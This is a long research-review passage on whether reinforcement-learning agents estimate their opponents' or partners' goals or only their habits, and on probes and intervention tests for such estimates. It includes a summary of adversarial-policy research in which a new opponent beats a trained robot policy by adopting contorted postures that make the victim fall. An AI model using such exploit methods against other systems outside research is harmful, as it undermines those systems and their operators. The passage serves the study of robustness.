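If an agent plays differently against different opponents without any outside hint, something it has stored or observed must vary with the opponent. In the broad sense, the agent has an estimate of the opponent's type. But we can't tell from how it adapts what the estimate is about, because different estimates can produce the same play.

An agent facing the earlier opponent, which cooperates with probability x after the agent cooperates and y after the agent defects, could estimate both probabilities and thus the opponent's policy. It could also keep only the difference x − y, which is enough to choose the best reply. Or it could cooperate for a few rounds, defect for a few more, and then continue with whichever earned more. This last method requires the agent to track its own earnings but not to represent the opponent's policy.

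All three agents would end up cooperating with an opponent whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, and with one whose probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. Only the first agent's memory has to distinguish the two opponents. A researcher who saw only the moves and scores after the agents' play had settled could not tell the agents apart.

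## Whether the estimates follow goals when goals and habits come apart

Partners can also behave identically for different reasons. Suppose one cook goes wherever the onions are, another always walks left, and the onions are on the left. Each follows its rule with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes right. Each direction is as likely under one rule as under the other, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. An agent that starts with even odds on the two rules still has even odds after a hundred trips.

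Once somebody moves the onions to the right, the onion-seeker goes right with probability 0.9 and the left-walker with probability 0.1, so one trip to the right favours the onion-seeker by 9 to 1. A second trip raises the odds to 81 to 1.

Until the cook makes that first trip, an agent that considers both rules equally likely gives a trip to the right a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Any greater confidence must come from its training population, since the hundred earlier trips fit both rules equally well. An agent that trained with onion-seekers in kitchens where the onions' location varied will expect the cook to turn right. An agent that trained in one kitchen, with the onions always on the left, had no reason to learn either prediction.

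### What a fair test has to change

A fair test keeps the partner's goal fixed and changes the surroundings until the goal and the partner's habits predict different actions. Moving the onions exposes a cook that always walks left, but not one with a slightly cleverer habit, such as stepping towards the onions whenever they are in sight. The test therefore needs new obstacles too, such as a wall that this cook will walk into but a cook that plans will go round. Removing an obstacle also helps, because a cook that has always walked round a table may keep to its old route after the table has gone, while a cook that plans will walk straight across. A new layout changes every route at once, so the agent can't rely on memorised routes.

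The partners should also want different things. If they all want onions, the agent can correctly predict that each will head for the onions without using that partner's past actions. Each kind of partner should appear equally often in each kitchen. Otherwise the agent may attribute an effect of the kitchen to the partner, an error much like type confounding.

Researchers should read the agent's prediction after the onions have moved but before the cook reacts. Otherwise, an agent that had tracked only the cook's habit could see one trip to the right and start predicting more of them.

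That reading shows which assumption the agent started with. To test whether it can tell an onion-seeker from a left-walker, researchers have to let it see one trip and then check its prediction for the next. After a trip to the right, the agent should expect another with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a trip to the left, it should expect a trip to the right with probability 0.18. Moving the onions again between the two trips, to somewhere neither cook has been, would show whether the agent had merely replaced "walks left" with "walks right".

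Researchers who use a probe should train it in some kitchens and test it in others, since a probe trained in all of them could learn a separate code for each. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a further check for models that predict where an agent is heading. The check is whether the model still ranks the true goal above a place the agent likes less at the moment the agent passes closest to that place.

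### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to find other agents' goals in the internal activity of agents trained for reward. Three agents moved around a flat space with three landmarks. They earned more reward when each landmark had an agent close to it and less when they collided, so they had to divide the landmarks among themselves without communicating.

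Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. It received 14 numbers: the agent's own position and velocity, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to its own. It did not receive the others' velocities. After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues recorded the networks' activity in 4,000 more. They then trained a linear probe for each of the 25 time steps to predict which landmark each agent would cover at the end, and tested the probes on a quarter of the episodes.

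The probe predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy from the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate from the second hidden layer and from the raw observations, and no better than chance from the agent's actions. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to transform its observations in a way that made the other agents' intentions explicit. They suggested that the second layer contained less of this information because it was closer to the choice of action.

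They also tested whether the agents could work with unfamiliar partners by grouping one trained agent with two scripted ones, each of which went straight to a fixed landmark and stayed there. The trained agent only had to take the remaining landmark. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the three agents covered all the landmarks in one training run. The figures in brackets show how often the agent had taken that landmark with its training partners, counting only episodes in which each landmark had exactly one agent.

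| Trained agent | Only landmark 1 free | Only landmark 2 free | Only landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% (74%) | 42% (25%) | 3% (1%) |
| Agent 2 | 28% (25%) | 75% (75%) | 2% (0%) |
| Agent 3 | 5% (1%) | 2% (0%) | 78% (99%) |

The three trained agents together covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes. With the scripted partners, agent 1 beat that rate when its favourite landmark was free, but almost always failed when only its least favoured landmark was free. The other training runs showed a similar pattern.

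The agents had divided the landmarks by convention, much as the blind agents of Tessera and colleagues later settled into a pattern. Each agent always saw a given partner in the same place in its list of inputs, so it could rely on that partner going to its usual landmark. Matiisen and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the agents' order in every episode. With the order shuffled, the agents succeeded about as often with the scripted partners as with one another. Sharing one network among all three agents made them much worse with one another but better with the scripted partners. Training several versions of each agent, to give each more varied partners, improved their results together but didn't close the gap.

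The successful probe and the 3% failure came from different agents. Matiisen and colleagues ran the main probe on shuffled agents because the unshuffled ones were too predictable. A probe could predict that agent 3 would end at landmark 3 and be right almost every time without using any information from the network. The experiments therefore don't show that agents worked out their partners' destinations and then ignored them.

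### Why a decoded destination need not be a goal

The probe beat chance at the first time step, before any agent had moved. The network had no memory and couldn't see the others' velocities, so it can't have inferred anything from their behaviour by then. It could still use the starting positions, since an agent that starts beside a landmark is likely to cover it. That prediction is useful, but it would be the same for any partner in the same place. Accuracy rose later in the episode, as one would expect if the agents simply got closer to their destinations.

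The agent's own plan also contains information about where the others are going. If three agents always end at different landmarks, a probe that could read only the agent's own destination would still predict each partner's correctly half the time, because only two landmarks would remain. This alone could account for the lower end of the 50–70% range.

Training may also explain little of the hidden layer's advantage over the raw observations. A linear probe can't identify the landmark nearest to an agent from coordinates, because distance isn't a linear function of coordinates. Even a hidden layer with random weights would make some of that information easier to extract. Matiisen and colleagues did not compare the trained network with an untrained one.

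Even a perfect probe would not show whether an agent's estimates follow its partner's goal or its partner's habits. "It will end at landmark 2" is a correct prediction for a partner whose goal is landmark 2, for one that always goes to the nearest landmark when that is landmark 2, and for one following a memorised route there. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have had to let an agent watch a partner in one arrangement of landmarks and then test its prediction about the same partner in another. An agent with no memory can't carry information about a partner from one arrangement to the next, so it has no estimate of the partner's lasting goal to test.

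Aru, one of Matiisen's co-authors, was later more cautious. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites a 2023 work by Aru and others for the concern that deep networks may solve tasks about other minds by using shortcuts.

An agent with a memory can do more within a single episode. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained an assistant alongside a "principal" that could see which shape of object earned reward. The assistant couldn't see this and had to learn it from the principal's actions. It performed nearly as well as an assistant that was told the shape, and sometimes learned from the principal standing still. The shape is a goal, and the assistant evidently learned it. But the assistant had trained with only one principal, so the two may have developed a private code in which standing still meant something it wouldn't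 mean with another partner.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Developmental psychologists have long used a test much like the one with the onions. An infant watches an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and the experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. If the infant looks longer when the actor reaches for the other toy in the old place, the infant presumably expected the actor to reach for the same toy as before. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021) turns this and several related experiments into a test for machines.

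The benchmark shows simple shapes moving about a grid seen from above. In each episode, the observer sees eight trials in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by a test trial that ends in either an expected or an unexpected way. A model passes if its predictions are further off for the unexpected ending, so guessing scores 50%. The tasks cover most of the changes that a fair test needs:

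- The preferred object and the other object switch places.
- A wall makes the preferred object unreachable, so the agent should settle for the other one.
- An obstacle disappears, and the agent should take the new short route and not its familiar detour.
- A new agent appears, which need not share the old one's preference.
- An agent that has always taken needless detours goes on doing so, which should be less surprising than the same detour by an agent that had been efficient.

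Another task involves a key that the agent needs only while a barrier surrounds its goal.

Models train on simpler videos that contain only expected endings. In one kind, an agent chooses consistently between two objects, but both are right beside it. A model has to combine what it learns from these videos with what it learns about longer journeys from videos with a single object.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning. Its model, HBToM, keeps a probability for each object an agent might prefer and an estimate of how efficiently the agent moves. If the model starts with equal weight on two objects and a uniform prior over strengths of preference, eight choices of the blue object raise the probability of a ninth to 9/10. When a wall cuts off the blue object, the model removes that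 object from the possible goals and rescales the other probabilities.

The benchmark came with three networks, two that predict an agent's next move and one that predicts the next frame of the video. Their design follows ToMnet, whose embeddings had separated planners by which object they preferred. Later, Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a transformer on the videos. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built IRENE, which receives the position, colour and shape of everything on the grid and represents how these items are arranged relative to one another. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each system judged correctly.

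| What changes | Move predictor, no recurrence | Move predictor, recurrent | Frame predictor | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects switch places | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| New agent appears | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Preferred object out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Agent was inefficient before | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |

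The network without recurrence scored 26.3% because it had learned the habit and predicted, in about three quarters of pairs, that the agent would return to the old place. The scores near 50% in the same row are harder to interpret. The eight earlier trials all used one layout, with the object in roughly the same spot, so they fit "goes to the blue object" and "goes to that corner" equally well. An observer with no assumption either way should score 50%. The training videos should have supplied the assumption, since their agents chose the same object wherever it lay, but most of the networks failed to apply it to a longer journey.

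The video transformer did apply the preference. Hein and Diepold left out parts of the earlier trials one at a time and found that the model's predictions often depended most on the last moments of a trial, when the agent reached its object. But the model didn't connect the preference with a particular agent. In the task with a new agent, it scored no better than chance, and in 28% of cases its predicted video showed the familiar agent where the new one should have been. A game-playing agent that made the same mistake would expect its next opponent to have the same goal as its last one.

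Some of the transformer's other successes came from shortcuts. In the training videos, the key was always next to the agent. In the tests it was usually far away, yet in 47% of cases the transformer predicted that the agent would at least partly reach the key on its first step. Hein and Diepold trained linear probes to read the positions of agents, goals, keys and locks from the network, and the errors were generally smaller in deeper layers. They trained and checked these probes on videos of the simpler kind used in training, so the probes don't show whether the network still represents a goal after a switch.

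IRENE showed the opposite pattern to the transformer. It scored between 75% and 79% with a new agent in the two reported results, but only 48.5% when the objects switched places. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can tie preferences to particular agents. They may be right, because the objects move around during the earlier trials of the new-agent task, so a preference for an object can be told apart from a preference for a place. But a reduced version of IRENE, which represented only how neighbouring things were arranged, scored 98% on the new-agent task and only 32% on one of the tests of whether agents take efficient routes. It may have detected some other difference between the videos with new and familiar agents, since it did so poorly on how agents reach their goals.

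All the networks in the table scored at least 74% when the preferred object was out of reach. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, point out that a model can score this well without knowing what the agent prefers. If only one object is reachable, the model can easily predict that the agent will go there, and if both are, the prediction is less certain. The networks' scores of over 90% for expecting an efficient agent to take a new short route have a similar explanation, because every agent in the training videos moved efficiently.

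HBToM's near-perfect scores show that the videos contain enough information, but the model didn't have to learn how agents pursue goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it a planner, a description of how the grid works and direct access to the positions of objects. They also tuned its measure of surprise on artificial examples resembling the tests.

When Stojnić and colleagues showed the benchmark's videos to 11-month-olds, the infants met its standard only in part. They looked longer when the agent went to the other object in the old place, though in the larger of two experiments the difference only just reached statistical significance. They also looked longer when an agent kept taking a detour it no longer needed. In the other four tasks, they showed no clear expectation. One suggested reason is that infants took the changed walls to mean the agent was now somewhere else, where it might want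 something different. The same caution applies to tests of trained agents, because an agent that has met partners whose preferences vary from kitchen to kitchen would be right not to carry its estimate over to a new one.

### Telling goal-seekers from creatures of habit

More recently, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested people and large models on the same distinction in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, since revised to cover newer models. They showed videos in which a girl or a dog approaches one of two objects, and the objects then switch places. In a second set of videos, a pendulum knocks a ball or another lifeless thing towards one of the objects. The correct prediction is that the girl will approach the same object in its new place and the ball will repeat its path. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 for adults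 and for the newer model from each of four developers.

| | Living actor follows object | Lifeless actor repeats path |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |

Either column alone could mislead, because a model that always predicted a repeat of the earlier path would score 0 in the first and 100 in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 tended towards this pattern, while GPT-5.2 tended towards the opposite and sometimes predicted that the ball would follow the object. Only Qwen 3.5 Plus matched or beat adults on both, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from them on either. Most of the older versions scored close to chance. So a general-purpose model can pass a simple test like this without special training for it. It presumably draws on what it has learned about girls and balls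 from text and pictures, whereas the agents in a game are seldom so clearly labelled.

Treger and Ullman's experiments with smaller networks come closer to the problem of the two cooks. Half of the actors in their data followed objects and half returned to places. The network was shown what an actor did after the objects switched places once. It then had to predict what the same actor would do with new objects, so a single demonstration was enough to determine the right answer. An ordinary network reached only 65% accuracy on actors it had not seen before, where guessing would give 50%. A network that also received a label for each actor, "animate" or "inanimate", soon reached 100%.

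The label didn't explain how each kind of actor behaves, so both networks had to learn this from examples. The ordinary network had trouble mostly with identifying the kind of actor from the demonstration. It had only 640 training examples, and in a related task its accuracy rose from about 60% to 85% as Treger and Ullman gave it more data. Population training provides far more examples, but an agent trained for reward gets much less direct feedback about its predictions.

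### Agents that play from their own memory

None of these observers plays a game. Stojnić and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can't be applied to the benchmark, because the benchmark has no agent to control and no reward. The question for population-trained agents is whether a memory shaped by play contains an estimate that would pass the same kind of test.

No population-trained agent appears to have passed a test of whether its memory tracks an opponent's goals rather than its habits, though such a result may have been overlooked. Several experiments include part of such a test. The cycling partners that Tessera and colleagues' agents learned to follow had habits but no goals. The held-out opponents of Simplex-NeuPL played the same game as the familiar ones, so an opponent whose goal was to collect rock would have looked the same as one that collected it out of habit.

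*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) is closer, since it varies both partners and surroundings. It uses a linear classifier to predict from an agent's internal activity whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. This tests for the partner's skill, and partners who differ in skill may still share a goal, such as getting onions.

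*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) covers what partners prefer, and tests its agent with 12 held-out partners that have different preferences. But the agent tracks its partner through a separate module, which the developers train directly on the partner's state. If that module still tracked a partner's goal in a new kitchen, the result would show that a network can learn to do this with supervision, as ToMnet did, but not that it can learn to do so from reward.

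*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested two kinds of transformer agent that have to adapt from their history of play. The agents were paired with unseen teammates in kitchens that resembled the training kitchens but required a different division of work, and their returns were close to zero or negative. In a simpler test with familiar kitchens, a longer history brought no consistent improvement either. The agents clearly failed to adapt, but the cause is unclear because the teammate and the kitchen changed together. The agents may have misjudged the teammate's goal, or judged it correctly but been unable to work out a new plan for themselves.

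Standard training may explain why the evidence is so limited. Developers often train an Overcooked agent in one kitchen at a time, where the onion pile never moves. The agent's best response is then the same in every game whether it estimates that its partner "walks left" or "wants onions", so it earns no extra reward for telling the two apart.

Researchers could build a better experiment from existing methods. They could give some partners private rewards, as Yu and colleagues did, have others follow fixed routes, and train a recurrent agent with all of them while the ingredients and walls move during each game. The agent's best action would have to depend on where its partner was about to go. Researchers could then train a probe on some layouts and test whether it can predict the partner's next destination from the agent's memory in other layouts, just after the ingredients move and before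 the partner takes a step.

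## Whether agents act on their estimates

Even if a probe can read a partner's next destination from an agent's memory, the agent might not use that information to choose its own action. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. A probe could always read from the network which player was due to move. But when the researchers pushed the network's activity from its average for "X to move" towards its average for "O to move", the change did not by itself determine the model's move. To find out whether an agent uses an estimate, researchers have to change the estimate and see whether the agent plays differently.

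### Three interventions

The four views predict different results for three kinds of experiment. Researchers can remove an agent's estimate by overwriting the numbers that carry it, for instance with zeros. They can replace it with the estimate the agent forms against a different type of opponent. Or they can leave the agent's memory alone and hide the opponent from view partway through a match.

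| View | Estimate removed | Estimate replaced | Opponent hidden midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents win without identifying anyone | Play hardly changes | Play hardly changes | Agent plays the same way whoever the opponent is |
| Agents track patterns of behaviour | Agent stops adapting to its opponent | Agent plays as if its opponent had the other's habits | Agent keeps countering the habits it saw |
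| Agents attribute goals | Agent stops adapting to its opponent | Agent plays as if its opponent had the other's goal, even in new surroundings | Agent keeps expecting its opponent to pursue the same goal, even in new surroundings |
| Agents keep only what changes their best reply | Agent stops adapting to its opponent | Agent switches to the reply that suits the other opponent | Agent keeps to the reply it had settled on |

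The second and fourth views are hard to separate this way. If two opponents have different habits but the same best reply, an agent that knows their habits will also treat them alike. Only a probe of the agent's memory could show that it distinguishes them.

Replacing an agent's estimate with one for a different opponent is the most informative of the three interventions, because random disruption to the network is unlikely to produce the correct reply to that opponent. Removing the estimate is less informative, since the disruption alone can lower the agent's score. Hiding the opponent from the start of a match is the least informative, because even an agent that doesn't identify its opponent may need to see where that opponent is.

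### A foraging agent with a heatmap

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, removed an estimate from trained agents. In their game, two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid with walls. The first to reach a piece of food earns 1 point, or each earns half a point if they arrive together. Each player sees up to two squares away in thick fog and up to five in thin fog. One map has seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, and the other has five close together. Both maps are symmetric, so the value of the game to each player is half the food, or 3.5 points on the first map and 2.5 on the second.

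The agent's opponent model is a transformer that takes in up to 50 of the agent's past observations, along with the changes between them, which can show where the opponent disappeared into the fog. It produces a heatmap that gives each square a probability of being the opponent's next destination. After each training game, Petran and Edelkamp labelled every moment with the square where the opponent next collected food, or with its final position if it collected no more. They blurred the labels so that near misses would count as smaller errors, and trained the transformer to minimise

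Σ G(i, j) log [G(i, j) / Ĝ(i, j)],

where G is the blurred label, Ĝ is the heatmap and the sum runs over all squares. The heatmap then goes into the network that chooses the agent's actions, as an extra layer on its map of walls and food. The estimate therefore comes from explicit training on where opponents ended up and did not emerge from reward.

An agent may not use an estimate it is given. In Petran and Edelkamp's early runs, the transformer and the action network both started untrained, so the transformer's first heatmaps were noise. The action network learned to ignore them and did not start using them later. The researchers solved this by first training the transformer on games between scripted players.

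The baseline agent had the same action network but no heatmap. Both agents trained against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food unless it estimates that the agent is closer. The more reliable of two training methods had the agents learn from three steps of reward at a time. With that method, on the scattered map, the agent with the heatmap recovered 95% of the game's value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, compared with 77% and 88% for the baseline.

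With the other method, which used one step of reward at a time, the baseline often failed to learn. Its three runs in thin fog on the scattered map reached only 37–46% of the game's value. One of its runs in thick fog collapsed completely, while the agent with the heatmap never collapsed.

On the crowded map, the baseline reached at least 90% of the game's value with the three-step method, and the heatmap added at most 0.23 points. A player that loses a race there can soon reach other food, so predicting the opponent's destination helps little.

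### The blindfold test

Petran and Edelkamp also tested the agents against two opponents they had not trained with. One was a forager that picks a piece of food at random and sticks to it. The other was a chaser that sees through the fog. It considers only the food it can reach before the agent, goes to the piece nearest the agent, and waits there. They then repeated all the tests with every value in the heatmap set to zero. The table gives average points on the scattered map after three-step training.

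| Opponent | Fog | Baseline | With heatmap | Heatmap zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager (used in training) | Thick | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.23 |
| Greedy forager (used in training) | Thin | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.02 |
| Random forager | Thick | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.10 |
| Random forager | Thin | 2.29 | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Chaser | Thick | 1.97 | 2.09 | 1.71 |
| Chaser | Thin | 2.27 | 2.29 | 2.17 |

With the heatmap working, the agent's advantage over the baseline carried over to the random forager, at 0.31 points in thick fog and 0.52 in thin fog. The first figure is uncertain because the advantage varied by about that much between the three training runs. The transformer's preliminary training had also included this kind of forager, so the forager was new only to the action network.

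Against the chaser, the advantage shrank to 0.12 and 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's destination depends on the map, which the fog hides from the agent, while the chaser's destination depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows.

Zeroing the heatmap after training tests whether the agent needs it during play. If the agent keeps its advantage, the heatmap must have helped it learn. Comparing agents trained with and without an opponent model can't distinguish help during training from help during play. For example, *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) found that a cyber-defence agent without an opponent model scored 16 points lower against one kind of attacker and 10 lower against another, but the model could have helped at either stage.

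After three-step training, zeroing the heatmap removed the whole advantage in five of the six cases, so the agents relied on the heatmap during play. After one-step training on the scattered map, agents with a zeroed heatmap kept an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 points over the unstable baseline, excluding the run that collapsed. On the crowded map in thick fog, zeroing the heatmap reduced the agents' advantage over the baseline only from 0.57 to 0.53 in games against the greedy forager. In these harder training conditions, much of the benefit came from more stable learning. Petran and Edelkamp did not establish whether the predictions themselves stabilised learning or whether any structured summary of past observations would have done so.

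The values in a real heatmap add up to 1, so the agents had never received one that was all zeros. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the drop in score therefore reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. The agents must still have been using the heatmap, because changing an input that a network ignores has no effect. Against the greedy forager, zeroing the heatmap lowered the score by 1.10 points in thick fog and 0.48 in thin fog, as one would expect if agents relied on the heatmap more when they could see less.

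In thin fog, a simpler estimate could largely replace the heatmap. When both agents also received a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the average advantage of the agent with the heatmap across both training methods fell from 0.96 points to 0.04, partly because that agent did worse. In thick fog, the advantage fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

The heatmap also estimates only where the opponent is going now, not what type of opponent it is. A greedy forager and a random one heading for the same food should produce much the same heatmap. The experiment shows that an agent can use an estimate of its opponent's immediate goal, but not that it would use an estimate of the opponent's type.

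### Robots that did better without seeing their opponent

Hiding an opponent can improve an agent's results. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat simulated robots that had trained by self-play against old versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

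Gleave and colleagues then fixed the runner's view of the blocker at a typical starting position. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker, but its losses against the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. Seeing the blocker had helped the runner against familiar opponents but made it vulnerable to the new one.

The researchers also recorded the activity of each victim's policy network as 128 numbers and fitted a statistical model to the activity from games against one normal opponent. Activity in games against the new opponents was the least probable under this model. Activity against other normal opponents was nearly as probable as activity in further games against the first one, except in a wrestling game between humanoid robots.

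The new opponents had learned particular positions that made their victims act badly. Unusual activity cannot fully explain the defeats, because opponents that moved at random produced activity almost as improbable but won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in wrestling.

The runner had no memory, so it could react to the blocker's current position but could not build up an estimate of the blocker's type over the match. Its response to the fallen blocker is therefore hard to explain as mistaking it for another type of opponent. Some victims in the other games did have a memory, and Gleave and colleagues found a similar though less clear pattern there. However, they recorded numbers only from the networks' feed-forward layers and did not test for a type estimate.

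The result conflicts with the principle that extra information never lowers an ideal Bayesian agent's expected reward. That principle assumes that the agent's prior correctly describes the opponents it will meet, and the runner's training had included nothing like the new blocker. Training the runner further against this blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10%, but Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker that beat the runner by tripping it up. AlphaStar's exploiters search for weaknesses in much the same way.

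### What happened when researchers swapped estimates

*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) reports an early swap test on agents that controlled wrestling robots. The researchers trained an encoder to turn a recorded match into a list of 100 numbers describing an opponent's policy, then trained agents that took this list as an input. When the researchers replaced the list with another opponent's or with zeros, the agents won less often, so they evidently used it. Zeros did the most harm, which Grover and colleagues attribute to their being unlike any real list. But the researchers measured only match results, so the test doesn't show whether an agent given another opponent's list played as it would have against that opponent.

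In a more recent experiment, an agent did act on swapped information, although the information was about a room and not an opponent. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained agents whose long-term memory is a short summary that they rewrite every 32 steps. The agents learned what to store from reward alone. In one task, an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. When the researchers replaced its summary with one from a different room, it looked for the key where that room's key had been.

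Wang and colleagues also reset the summary to the one every task starts with. In a card-counting task, the agent then did worse than one trained without a long-term memory. The agent was familiar with the reset summary, so a strange input is not an obvious explanation for the drop. It had apparently never learned to do the task without its memory. Petran and Edelkamp's agents may have fallen below the baseline for the same reason.

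The room's layout is a hidden variable, like an opponent's type. A similar technique works on networks that predict what others will do. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers to predict the joint behaviour of simple simulated agents that respond to one another. The transformers stored their beliefs about each agent separately. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to the ones Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The method did not work for every kind of simulated agent, and the transformers only made predictions, rather than choosing actions for reward.

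Language models have shown a weaker link between estimates and actions. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes to read beliefs about opponents and hidden cards from three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own written answers. But pushing the models' internal activity towards a particular belief changed their actions only slightly. Acting optimally on the beliefs that the probes read would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

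Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found that GPT-5.4 could use information about its opponent's belief when the prompt supplied it. In a repeated hide-and-seek game, the model chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 test decisions without help and in 96.3% when told what its opponent believed. Its main difficulty was inferring that belief from past rounds. These experiments test different things, since a model may handle a written statement better than the same information inside its network. Neither tested an agent trained for reward against a population of opponents.

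### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that replaces a population-trained agent's estimate of one opponent's type with its estimate of another's and checks whether its replies change to match, though one may have been overlooked. The nearest evidence on such agents comes from changing what they see. The winnings of the poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* fell by at least half when its developers hid the earlier hands, so it must have used them. When Mon-Williams and colleagues switched an agent's partner during a game, the agent's memory and its orders both changed, but the new partner's behaviour could have caused each change separately. They suggest starting an agent with its memory from an earlier game with the same partner, to see whether it adapts faster. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) altered the internal activity of simulated football players facing various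 opponents, but did not try to change an estimate of the opponent.

Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen would suit a swap. Researchers could record an agent's hidden state h₁ with a partner who is fast at preparing ingredients, and h₂ with one who is fast at serving, when the two kitchens are in the same state. Copying all of h₂ into the first game would also copy the agent's record of everything else that had happened. They could instead replace only the part that carries the partner's speeds:

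h′ = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁),

where P picks out the directions that the probe uses to read those speeds. If h₁ is (3, 1, 7), h₂ is (−2, 4, 5) and the probe reads only the first number, h′ is (−2, 1, 7).

If the agent acts on its estimate, swapping in its estimate of the second partner should make it tell the first partner to serve. Suppose it gives that order with probability 0.1 before the swap, and 0.9 when it really has the second partner. If the swap raises the probability to 0.7, it has closed 0.6 of the 0.8 gap, or 75%. As controls, the researchers should also swap in an estimate from another game with the same kind of partner, and make a random change of the same size. Neither should have much effect. If the real swap has no effect either, the agent may be ignoring its estimate, or it may be relying on a second copy that the probe missed.

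The researchers would also need to let the game continue after the swap. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing an action also changes the history that later decisions depend on. In the kitchen, the agent should soon notice that its partner is slow at serving and correct the false estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a false estimate could last much longer. If researchers gave an agent facing tit-for-tat the estimate it forms when facing always-defect, the agent would defect, and tit-for-tat would defect in return. As long as the agent kept defecting, it would see no evidence that its estimate was wrong.

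A swap could also show whether the estimate is about goals or habits. Suppose an agent's partner wants tomatoes, and researchers replace the agent's estimate of that partner with its estimate of another, which has always fetched onions from the left. They then move the onions to the right and record the agent's next action before the partner moves. The agent should act as if its partner were about to go right if the estimate is of a goal, or left if it is of a habit.
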